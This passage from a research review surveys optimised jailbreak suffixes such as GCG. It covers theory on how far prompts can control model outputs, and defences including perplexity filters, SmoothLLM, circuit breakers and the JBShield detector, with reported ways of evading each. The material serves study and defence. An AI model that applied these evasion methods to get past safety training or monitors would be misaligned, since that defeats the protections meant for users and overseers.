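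These are correlations, and the one with push is partly expected, because a low activation along the refusal direction just before a reply may largely indicate that the model is about to comply. Ball and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention to test whether changing these quantities would change the success rate, and both had small effects.

Vicuna rephrased each request in ten ways. The correlation between the change in refusal activation and the change in attack success was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction, but they correspond to only about 0.6% and 3% of the variation in success. Vicuna could also put requests into hypothetical scenarios, which may have made them easier to answer for reasons other than the change in refusal activation.

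The researchers also added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The best of six weights for this reward raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% (552 to 855 successes in 40,000 tests). A reward for sideways movement raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% (29 to 53 successes in 2,000 tests). In both cases, the largest weights made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. These gains are modest evidence of a causal effect, because the tests used only 20 requests and the researchers chose the best weight from the same results. Huang and colleagues obtained a much larger gain on Llama 3, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model and the form of the penalty.

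### Are the strings meaningless?

An optimised string can look like nonsense to people and still carry the meaning of an ordinary prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for such strings deliberately. They took an ordinary prompt, had Vicuna 7B write 100 replies to it, and used GCG to find a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the replies, the search looks for

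$$\max_s \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid s)$$

This is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the KL divergence between the replies to the two prompts. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 read the replies and guess the prompt.

One original prompt was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4's fluent guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", left out the number and had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. The optimised string had a divergence of only 3.7. It was mostly gibberish, but it contained "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two".

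The best version of the search started from GPT-4's guess, so some of the readable words in its strings may come from that guess. This version produced a closer match than GPT-4 for 92% of 100 prompts. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4 only 54% of the time.

Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of the strings to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. GPT-4 gave the top rating to replies for 71 strings on Vicuna, 75 on Google's Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The search had used only Vicuna, so these strings must contain information that different models interpret in similar ways.

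At least some of the odd tokens in an optimised string contribute to its effect. Replacing tokens at random harmed optimised strings more than ordinary prompts in every model family tested. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that optimised prompts were more sensitive to shuffling than ordinary ones in some families, and less sensitive or about the same in others. Word order may therefore matter for some strings, while others may work more like a collection of keywords.

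Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models could answer plain-English questions about garbled passages. To garble a passage, they shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks, then searched for token replacements that made Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B more likely to translate the string back into the original. One set of passages contained invented facts, which the models could not have learned in training. The other contained 100 easy maths problems.

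| Models and task | Original passage | Shuffled passage | Optimised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models used in the search, invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Five other models, invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Two models used in the search, maths | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five other models, maths | 88% | 27% | 54% |

Models answered about half of the questions about invented facts from the shuffled words alone, so they can find many answers by picking out keywords. Optimisation made the passages considerably easier to understand, even for models that were not used in the optimisation. The maths results were worse, probably because a solution depends on how several quantities relate to each other. Duan and colleagues conclude that models ignore irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. This can be true of their passages even though replacing tokens at random harmed the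 strings of Melamed and colleagues, because tokens that look irrelevant to a person may still help a model.

Duan and colleagues also trained base models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and ordinary answers. These models did about as well in chat as models trained on the readable instructions, winning 49.7% of comparisons on average. This result is weaker evidence that the models understood the garbled text, because the answers alone can teach a model a lot about how to respond. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B scored 58% after training on garbled instructions and 60% after training on blank ones. But two other models did clearly worse on the same questions with blank instructions than with garbled ones.

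Both of these searches rewarded strings for preserving the meaning of an existing text. A jailbreak search rewards strings only for producing the target opening, so they need not contain a hidden message. The attention measurements suggest that jailbreak strings do more than disguise an ordinary instruction. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with handwritten ones that told the model in plain English to cooperate and begin its reply affirmatively. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the handwritten ones at the last template token.

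## How much of a model's output can a prompt determine?

A prompt has a great deal of control over a model's next token, but short prompts can't produce every long output because there are more possible long outputs than short prompts. In tests on three open models, ten or fewer optimised tokens could nearly always make the true next token of a text the model's most probable prediction. On one of the models, they could do the same for almost half of a random sample of tokens, most of which had originally been very improbable. Researchers have tried to prove which behaviours a prompt can bring out, but their proofs depend on assumptions that real models may not meet.

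A suitable prompt may exist without a search finding it, and even a suitable prompt may not work reliably when the reply is sampled. For the earlier request about the colour of the sky, with "Bright green" as the target, there may be a 20-token string that makes this the model's most likely reply, but GCG may stop at a worse string. If the best string gives the target a probability of 40%, the model will still write something else 60% of the time.

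### Reachable sets

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues took their definitions in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system through its inputs. They divide the model's input into a prompt $u$ and a fixed text $x_0$ that follows it. An output $y$ is reachable from $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model write $y$ immediately after the fixed text. The reachable set contains all such outputs, and $R^k(x_0)$ contains those that a prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce. The definition assumes greedy decoding, in which software always picks the most likely next token, so each input has exactly one output.

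Nobody can list a whole reachable set, so Bhargava and colleagues measure control on a dataset of fixed texts and target outputs. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that dataset if

$$\Pr\{\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\} \le \epsilon$$

Suppose 970 of 1,000 targets have a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer. The model is then 10-0.03 controllable on this dataset, but the 0.03 could be very different for other texts or targets.

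In the experiments, the fixed texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, and each target was a single token. The search started with prompts of one to three tokens, built backwards from the fixed text by testing the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best token. If none of these worked, it ran GCG with four, six, eight and then ten tokens. The table shows how often the search found a working prompt.

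| Target token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token of the passage | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Each of the model's 75 likeliest next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Random token from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row includes many easy cases, since a language model often predicts the next token of an encyclopedia article correctly without any help. The second row covers less likely tokens, but is based on only 25 passages for the two smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40B.

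The random tokens are the most interesting, because nearly all of them were very unlikely to come next. A token's initial rank hardly predicted how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely next token. For some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, four tokens or fewer were enough. A prompt can therefore produce some outputs that have a low probability in ordinary use.

These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed working prompts for some of the random tokens it failed to produce. Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens, and each GCG run tested about 26,000 candidates.

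The results also concern only one output token. To force a longer output, the same prompt has to make each target token the most likely one in turn, and GCG's mixed results on exact strings show how much harder this is. Even the most likely token might have a probability of only 5%, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest, and random sampling would then usually pick a different one.

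### A limit for one attention head

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach for a single attention head. At each position of the fixed text, let $g$ be the total attention weight on the fixed text before the head scales the weights to add up to one, and let $D$ be the total weight on the prompt. If $a$ is what the head would output without the prompt, and $b$ is the average vector that the prompt contributes, the output is

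$$y = \frac{g}{g + D}\,a + \frac{D}{g + D}\,b$$

For $y$ to equal a chosen vector $y^*$, the parts of $a$ and $b$ that are perpendicular to $y^*$ have to cancel out. A prompt of $k$ tokens may be too weak for this, because the head's matrices limit both $D$ and the length of $b$. The theorem states that $y^*$ is unreachable if

$$\|a_\perp\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

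Here $a_\perp$ is the perpendicular part of $a$, and $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest vectors in the prompt and the fixed text. The three values of $\sigma$ are the largest factors by which the head's query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The quantity $e^{\alpha}$ is the largest weight that one prompt token can have.

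Suppose $g$ = 10, $e^{\alpha}$ = 2 and $\sigma_v M_u$ = 1, so each prompt token can offset at most 0.2. If $a_\perp$ has a length of 0.9, four tokens can offset only 0.8, so the output is unreachable. With five tokens the limit rises to 1.0, and the theorem no longer rules it out, but doesn't prove that a working prompt exists. A larger $g$ lowers the limit and makes outputs harder to reach. The paper's appendix suggests the opposite, which seems to be a slip.

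The first formula also shows that, within one layer, a prompt can take attention away from the fixed text but can't change how the head divides the remaining attention among the words of that text. If two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the prompt takes half of the total attention, their weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of three to two.

This limit doesn't extend to a whole model. By the second layer, the vectors for the fixed text already contain information from the prompt, so the ratios there can change. A model also has many heads per layer, further calculations between layers and connections that bypass the heads. And getting a particular next token only requires a prompt that gives that token the highest score, whereas the theorem concerns producing one exact vector.

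Even for one head, the bound can be very loose, because it assumes that every prompt token gets the largest possible attention weight. If $\alpha$ is 20, $e^{\alpha}$ is about 485 million, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

### Counting prompts and outputs

The counting argument from the memorisation tests gives a simpler limit, which applies to every model. Under greedy decoding, the $V^L$ prompts of $L$ tokens can produce at most $V^L$ outputs, which is fewer than the $V^T$ sequences of $T$ tokens whenever $T$ is greater than $L$. With a vocabulary of 32,000, ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 32,000 of all eleven-token sequences. Including shorter prompts makes almost no difference.

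At about 15 bits per token, a 15-token prompt can carry about 224 bits, while specifying ten random target tokens takes about 150. There are therefore about 3 × 10²² times as many possible prompts as targets, enough to cover every target. Some targets could still be unreachable, because many prompts could lead to the same few replies.

When a model's reply is sampled, every output has some probability, so an output counts as reachable only if some prompt gives it a probability of at least $p$. After any one prompt, the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one, so at most $1/p$ of them can reach $p$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ prompts of $L$ tokens, which can therefore make at most $V^L/p$ sequences of that length reachable. For ten-token prompts and a threshold of 1%, that is at most 0.3% of all eleven-token sequences. *On the Capability and Limitation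 of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for prompts that are short compared with the answer.

The outputs ruled out by the counting argument are mostly gibberish, because almost all possible sequences of tokens are gibberish. A short prompt can still make the model produce a long text that it has memorised, as the tests with famous quotes showed.

### Prompts that exist but searches miss

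The main task in *Claudini* is to make a model output ten random tokens using a 15-token string. A person could solve it simply by copying the ten target tokens into the string and using the other five to tell the model to repeat them. Among the search methods and coding agents in the study, only the GPT-5.5 agent used this idea. It put the target into the starting string within eight attempts.

On new targets for Qwen2.5 7B, a version of the method with a better starting string reduced the average loss to 0.04, compared with 4.02 for the strongest earlier method at its default settings. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 96% and 2% for each target token. The researchers left this version out of their main comparison because it did not improve the search itself.

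Searches that change one token at a time probably miss prompts that tell the model to repeat the target text, because the instruction and the target tokens each help little without the other. Whatever the reason, dozens of methods failed to find good prompts that existed, so a failed search is weak evidence that an output is unreachable.

Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some failures. They prove that deciding whether a working prompt exists is NP-complete if the prompt can be no longer than a constant times a fixed power of the answer's length. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The result holds even for a single request with a single answer under greedy decoding.

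The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which the goal is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a model and a task, so that a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find prompts for a particular real model. GCG often succeeds on Vicuna, for instance.

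### How prompt length matters

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any given model, short prompts have little effect on the average loss per token of a very long answer. If the prompt's length grows only as the square root of the answer's length, for example, the effect shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, because the prompt makes up an ever smaller share of the text that the model attends to.

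A short string can still determine whether a model writes a long answer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and a string raises the probability of the answer's opening from one in a million to one in two without affecting the rest. The total loss falls by 13.1, or 0.013 per token, but the whole answer is now 500,000 times as likely. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in chat models, where safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the reply.

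Once a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability for every request of the same length that ends in the same token, because the request is too small a part of the input to matter. Suppose ten such requests need ten different answers, each longer than its request. With one very long prompt for all of them, the average loss can't fall much below 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The model could reach that value by giving each answer a 10% chance regardless of the request.

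Both theorems establish only that a suitable length exists for each model. Attention in a real model can concentrate on a few tokens, so the effects might appear only at lengths far beyond the model's context window. Yu and colleagues also prove that prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but only for some models and tasks.

They also ask when a prompt that works on a sample of requests will work about as well on new ones. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their formula shows that a sample of about 176,000 requests is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rates on the sample and on new requests differ by at most ten percentage points. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests and found a suffix that worked on 84% of new ones on Llama 2. The guarantee needs far more examples than a typical search because it has to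 cover every prompt, model and type of request, including the worst combination.

### Soft prompts and prefixes

A soft prompt can hold much more information than a hard prompt of the same length, and the theoretical results for soft prompts are correspondingly stronger. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. They prove that a suitable soft prompt can make the network approximate any function from a broad class, provided the function doesn't change too abruptly.

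The construction makes the network imitate a classical statistical method that predicts the output for a new input by averaging known outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs are closer. Suppose the known examples are 2 → 10 and 4 → 20. For an input of 2.5, the method might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and predict 12. Because the network has learned nothing, the prompt has to supply all the information about the function. More accurate approximations may need longer prompts, larger vectors or a wider network.

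Other proofs choose the network as well as the prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) builds an eight-layer network with an unusual function in its first layer, which allows short prompts to approximate continuous functions. Yu and colleagues place a 2024 result by Petrov and colleagues in the same group because it also concerns networks designed to respond to prompts in this way. These proofs show that the architecture allows a prompt to have great control over the output, but not that training produces such a model.

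Some of the results concern prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors inside the model's layers as well as at its input. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a proof that a frozen model with suitable prefixes can approximate any continuous function on sequences. One attention head per layer is enough, but the number of layers must grow in proportion to the sequence length.

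The extra access improves results in practice. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, found that performance dropped significantly when the researchers trained vectors only at the input. They concluded that prefixes can express more than soft prompts at the input, which can express more than hard prompts. Longer prefixes worked better up to 200 vectors for summarising text and ten for describing tables, and slightly worse beyond that.

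Yu and colleagues prove that, for some sets of requests, hard prompts cannot steer any single model to every possible set of answers, even if prompt length can grow as a fixed power of answer length. If the answers have a maximum length, however, someone who knows the requests in advance can design a model that hard prompts can steer to any set of answers within that limit.

### Can a prompt produce any meaningful sentence?

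Random token sequences are a severe test of control, since nobody would normally want a model to write them. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) consider only meaningful sentences, which they define as sentences that could be assembled from pieces of text on the internet, even if they aren't true or sensible. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model write it with a probability close to one.

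Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are controllable, but they already assume much of this in a postulate on which the conclusion depends. The postulate is that every meaningful sentence has at least one meaningful input that leads to it. They acknowledge that testing the postulate by exhaustive search would be impossible in practice.

They also prove that a certain condition would be sufficient for control. Applied to real tokens, it requires that changing one particular token, with the rest of the text fixed, can produce every possible next token, each from a different choice. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition, because they often predict the same next token after many different changes to the text. Their formal model of a conversation is also unusually favourable to the user, because the user and the model take turns adding one token each, so the user types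 half of the text the theorem covers.

The restriction to meaningful sentences also applies to the inputs, which excludes most of the strings that GCG finds. Soatto and colleagues say that a model's behaviour after gibberish is unpredictable. Bhargava and colleagues allowed meaningless prompts for this reason, and often used them to bring very unlikely tokens to the top of the ranking.

### Prompts as evidence

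*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. In this account, a model trained on many kinds of sequence behaves roughly like a Bayesian reasoner. It starts with a probability for each kind, updates these as it reads, and uses them to predict the next token.

Suppose a model were trained on flips of two coins, one fair and one that always lands heads. After a prompt of 20 heads, the model would predict another head with near certainty. No prompt could make it behave like a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, because a single tail would prove that the coin was the fair one, and the model would predict a 50% chance of heads from then on. Genewein and colleagues argue that prompting has fundamental limits of this sort, and that only changing the weights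 can overcome them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a similar idea to argue that safety training can't fully protect a model. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small but not zero. If a prompt consists of text typical of the ill-behaved part, each sentence is evidence for that part and raises its weight. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence is 20 times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$. The ill-behaved part then has a weight of 14% after four sentences, 76% after five, and 98% after six.

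The theorem makes this precise. Each sentence of text has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good), and the ill-behaved part has an average of at most $\gamma$, which is negative. A prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is an average log ratio of probabilities that measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two parts. In the example, $\beta$ is about 3. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives 5.8, so six sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times less likely adds only about 2.3 sentences to the required length.

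The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem requires more. The ill-behaved part of the model has to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and each further sentence has to keep distinguishing it from the well-behaved part. A model with a 1% chance of being rude in each sentence, whatever came before, meets the abstract's condition, yet no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem also assumes that a persistent ill-behaved part remains after safety training, and whether this is true of real models is an empirical question.

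Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into two such parts, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of $P_-$. They sampled sentences from this copy and gave them to the original chat model as a prompt. A fit to the first few sentences predicted that about three would turn the chat model's behaviour negative, and this happened at a similar length. Adding the model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

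The same experiment on the base version of the model gave a value of $\beta$ about one fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would make each sentence of a hostile prompt more effective. The evidence comes from two traits, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from compliance with dangerous requests.

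The theory also covers some simple protections. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the length of the hostile prompt grows in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. In a conversation, the user also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. Drawing $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n / \beta$ to the length of the hostile prompt, or only about 1.5 sentences for 100 replies in the earlier example.

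The prompts in these proofs are several sentences in the style of the unwanted behaviour, and they resemble handwritten jailbreaks more than GCG's strings. The theorem gives a sufficient length, so it doesn't rule out shorter prompts, but it doesn't explain why 20 tokens of apparent gibberish can have the same effect.

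## What makes these attacks fail in practice?

Optimised strings often fail because the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, the model gives the opening words the attack forces but then refuses, or a filter detects the gibberish. Models that reason before they answer can be harder to attack, although measurements differ on how much reasoning helps. Defences that stop a standard attack usually do much worse when the attacker adapts to them. In 2025, researchers got past 12 published defences this way, mostly with readable text instead of gradient-optimised strings.

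### Missing gradients and too many queries

Someone attacking a closed model can't run the backward pass that GCG uses to shortlist tokens. If the service reports token probabilities, the attacker can still try random replacements and keep the ones that lower the loss. If it returns only text, the attacker can't measure the loss and has to judge whole replies.

The number of queries is also a problem. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 candidates, which would take about three days at one query per second, and a provider could notice so many nearly identical requests. Optimising on an open model avoids this, but the strings rarely transfer to recent closed models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) name the same three limits (access, queries and transfer) when explaining how their approach at OpenAI differs.

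These limits apply only to outsiders. Developers have the gradients of their own models, so they can test those models with attacks that users could not carry out.

### Forced openings that lead nowhere

An attack string may make the target opening likely and still produce a refusal or a useless answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that some replies to GCG prompts began with "Sure, here's a guide to" and then switched straight to a refusal. Getting past a detector doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. In one experiment in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), all 94 optimised strings evaded the detector, but only half produced harmful output.

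The attacker can respond by scoring the whole reply instead of its opening, as the REINFORCE version of GCG does, but this makes the search slower.

### Reasoning before the answer

If $r$ stands for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, the probability of a target answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x, s) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, s)\; p(y \mid x, s, r)$$

In an ordinary chat model, the target comes straight after the prompt, so one forward pass is enough to compute its probability. If the model writes out reasoning first, the target's probability is a sum over every possible reasoning text, and a search can only estimate it from samples. With 300 tokens of reasoning, sampling once for each of 512 candidates means generating about 150,000 tokens per step.

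For this reason, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* used GCG to try to make the model write a harmful answer at the start of its reasoning. The researchers attacked two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B that they had trained to reason about safety. One learned only from example replies, and the other also went through reinforcement learning.

| Result under GCG | With reinforcement learning | Examples only |
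|---|---|---|
| Replies that closed the reasoning properly | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Safe replies among these | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Safe replies among the rest | 83.8% | 78.9% |

Overall, about 90% of replies were safe with reinforcement learning and 82% without it. GCG often broke the format of the reasoning in the first version, but most of the broken replies were still safe. Some replies had a harmful answer in place of the reasoning, followed by a safe final answer. These counted as safe because the judge read only the final answer, but a user who could see the reasoning would already have the harmful text. The researchers also expect that more computation or a better target string would strengthen the attack.

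Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a stronger test on OpenAI's o1 models, using free vectors in place of tokens. They gave the models maths problems, put the vectors between two markers, and told the models to ignore any text between the markers. To produce a wrong answer, such as the correct result plus one, they optimised the vectors to make samples of the model's own reasoning, followed by the wrong answer, likely. They then tested the vectors on new problems.

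Without a limit, the attack's vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and a few of them were enough to succeed nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers limited the vectors to the average length of a real embedding, longer reasoning made the attack less successful on nearly all tasks, but with enough vectors it still worked well at every level of reasoning tested. The models sometimes reasoned for longer under attack, so the attack did not work by cutting their reasoning short. An attack using real tokens would probably succeed less often.

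People also needed more attempts when o1-preview reasoned for longer. Forty testers took an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages at the three levels in between were all close to 16.

Other comparisons found that reasoning made models easier to attack. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) ran attacks such as GCG on models with thinking switched on and off, and nearly all the models did worse with it on. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), prompts with a malicious suffix succeeded 29.9% of the time on reasoning models and 7.7% on others, although the gap across all types of attack was only about three percentage points. The paper suggests that reasoning models may treat a strange suffix as relevant, while other models ignore it. Tan and colleagues also found that attacks could exploit reasoning, particularly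 in coding tasks, where harmful intent is harder to recognise.

The type of attack explains some of this disagreement. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on fixed rather than optimised prompts, giving them between 100 and 16,000 tokens to reason with. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of prompt injections to ignoring about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plainly harmful requests however long it reasoned.

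The injection prompts explicitly told the model to ignore other instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule. It can be much harder to tell whether a request is harmful. Zaremba and colleagues likewise found little evidence that longer reasoning helped against misuse requests, because their automated attacker quickly found wordings that OpenAI's policies arguably allowed.

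*RAPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B devoted a smaller share of its reasoning to safety as jailbreak prompts became more complex, and that this share was larger when the model refused. The link with refusal is only a correlation, but it suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

Visible reasoning creates a further risk. If each token has an independent chance $q$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal something is

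$$1 - (1 - q)^L$$

With $q$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to injections fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. Some decline is inevitable under this measure, since adding text can't remove harmful content already there. How much the decline matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password is a success for the attacker wherever it appears, but an injected instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm.

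### Filters for improbable text

GCG's strings are usually so unlike ordinary writing that a language model can detect them. The standard measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose the four tokens of "The sky is blue" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0005, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0005, or about 6.7. If four tokens of gibberish have a probability of 0.0001 each, their perplexity is 10,000. A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 1,000 would block the gibberish and let the sentence through.

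A long message can hide a short string from this filter. If 180 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 10 and the other 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only 20. The filter therefore needs to check short stretches of text separately. A lower threshold catches more strings but also blocks more harmless messages that contain code, product numbers or a rare language.

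*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) found that perplexity filters easily detected standard GCG strings. An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the search objective or reject candidates above the threshold, but Jain and colleagues found this difficult with the search methods of the time. If only 1,000 of 32,000 tokens are plausible at each of 20 positions, the filter cuts the number of possible strings from about 10⁹⁰ to 10⁶⁰, and strings that work may be much rarer among those that remain.

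Boreiko and colleagues (2025) proposed a common limit for comparing attacks, based on how often short sequences of words occur in a very large collection of text. For pairs of words, the estimate is

$$p(w_2 \mid w_1) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}{\text{count}(w_1)}$$

If "sky" occurs a million times and "sky is" occurs 50,000 times, the probability of "is" after "sky" is 0.05. This measure doesn't depend on any particular language model, and anyone can check which word pairs make a prompt improbable. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted several attacks to stay within a limit on how improbable a prompt could be, the attacks succeeded less often against safety-trained models than earlier studies had reported. Searches over tokens still outperformed attacks written by language models, often by using rare word pairs that the limit allowed.

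A filter that flags improbable text can't stop an attack written in ordinary prose. Derya and Sunar point out that attackers can get around both perplexity filters and random changes to the input by making their prompts readable.

### Random changes to the input

Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 to exploit the fragility of optimised strings. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. This approach is consistent with the finding that replacing tokens at random harms optimised strings more than ordinary prompts.

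If a string still works on 20% of the changed copies, and the program makes ten copies and complies only when the string works on at least six, the attack succeeds just 0.6% of the time. But if the string works on 70% of the copies, the attack succeeds 85% of the time, so voting helps an attacker whose string survives most changes. An attacker can look for such a string by testing candidates on many changed copies, which takes much more computation per step. Readable attacks need less of this testing, because models trained on text with typing errors can cope with misspelt words.

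The defence also has drawbacks. Ten copies take about ten times as much computation, and the changes can damage an ordinary request, especially one containing code or numbers. Zaremba and colleagues note that Jain's group found paraphrasing the prompt can also make a model's answers worse, and that an attacker may find a text whose paraphrase is the original attack.

### Training against attacks

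Adversarial training makes the attack part of the model's training. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ measures how badly the model behaves, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\max_s \, \ell(\theta, x, s)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the worst string $s$ for each request $x$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that string less harmful. Running GCG from scratch after every weight update would take far too much computation, so Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced HarmBench in 2024, kept a pool of strings and updated them with a few GCG steps at a time as the model changed. Their model became much harder to attack with GCG, but improved much less against attacks written in ordinary language.

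Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect models against new ones, as research on image classifiers had already shown. Optimising new attacks during training gives meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack included.

Circuit breakers, a training method that Zou and other researchers introduced in 2024, work on the model's activations instead of its replies. The training changes the activations that normally lead to harmful output, so the model produces a refusal or incoherent text. In principle, this should work against any prompt that leads to the same activations. But the training can also disrupt ordinary answers. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* applied it to a version of Mistral and found that the model often gave gibberish in response to harmless prompts that sounded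 dangerous.

According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler later succeeded on every request against both released circuit-breaker models. They needed only three changes to the embedding attack used in the original evaluation. As with other embedding attacks, this result doesn't prove that an attack using real tokens could succeed too.

### Reading the model's activations

A defence can also monitor activations without changing the model. JBShield measures two signals in the activations for each prompt, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both are above their thresholds. Its developers reported that adapted versions of GCG had a 0% success rate against it on Llama 3 8B.

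Derya and Sunar re-examined JBShield in May 2026. Strings that only suppressed the model's refusal direction succeeded in at most 6.1% of cases, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. When the researchers also took the detector into account, up to 53.4% of the strings produced harmful output without detection, with an average of 46.2% across five settings. Every string still triggered the jailbreak signal, but that signal alone wasn't enough for JBShield to flag the prompt. Against a version of JBShield that adjusts the activations instead of blocking the prompt, the highest success rate was 30.7%.

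These percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate string. In the best setting, the search produced 88 strings for 100 requests, so 53.4% means about 47 successes in 100 requests. The tests covered only one model.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that looks for unusual combinations of activations. It collects 15 measurements of how closely the activations align with the refusal direction, at several layers and token positions. If $f$ is the list of measurements for a prompt, $\mu$ is the average list for ordinary prompts (harmless and harmful), and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary together, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

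$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}$$

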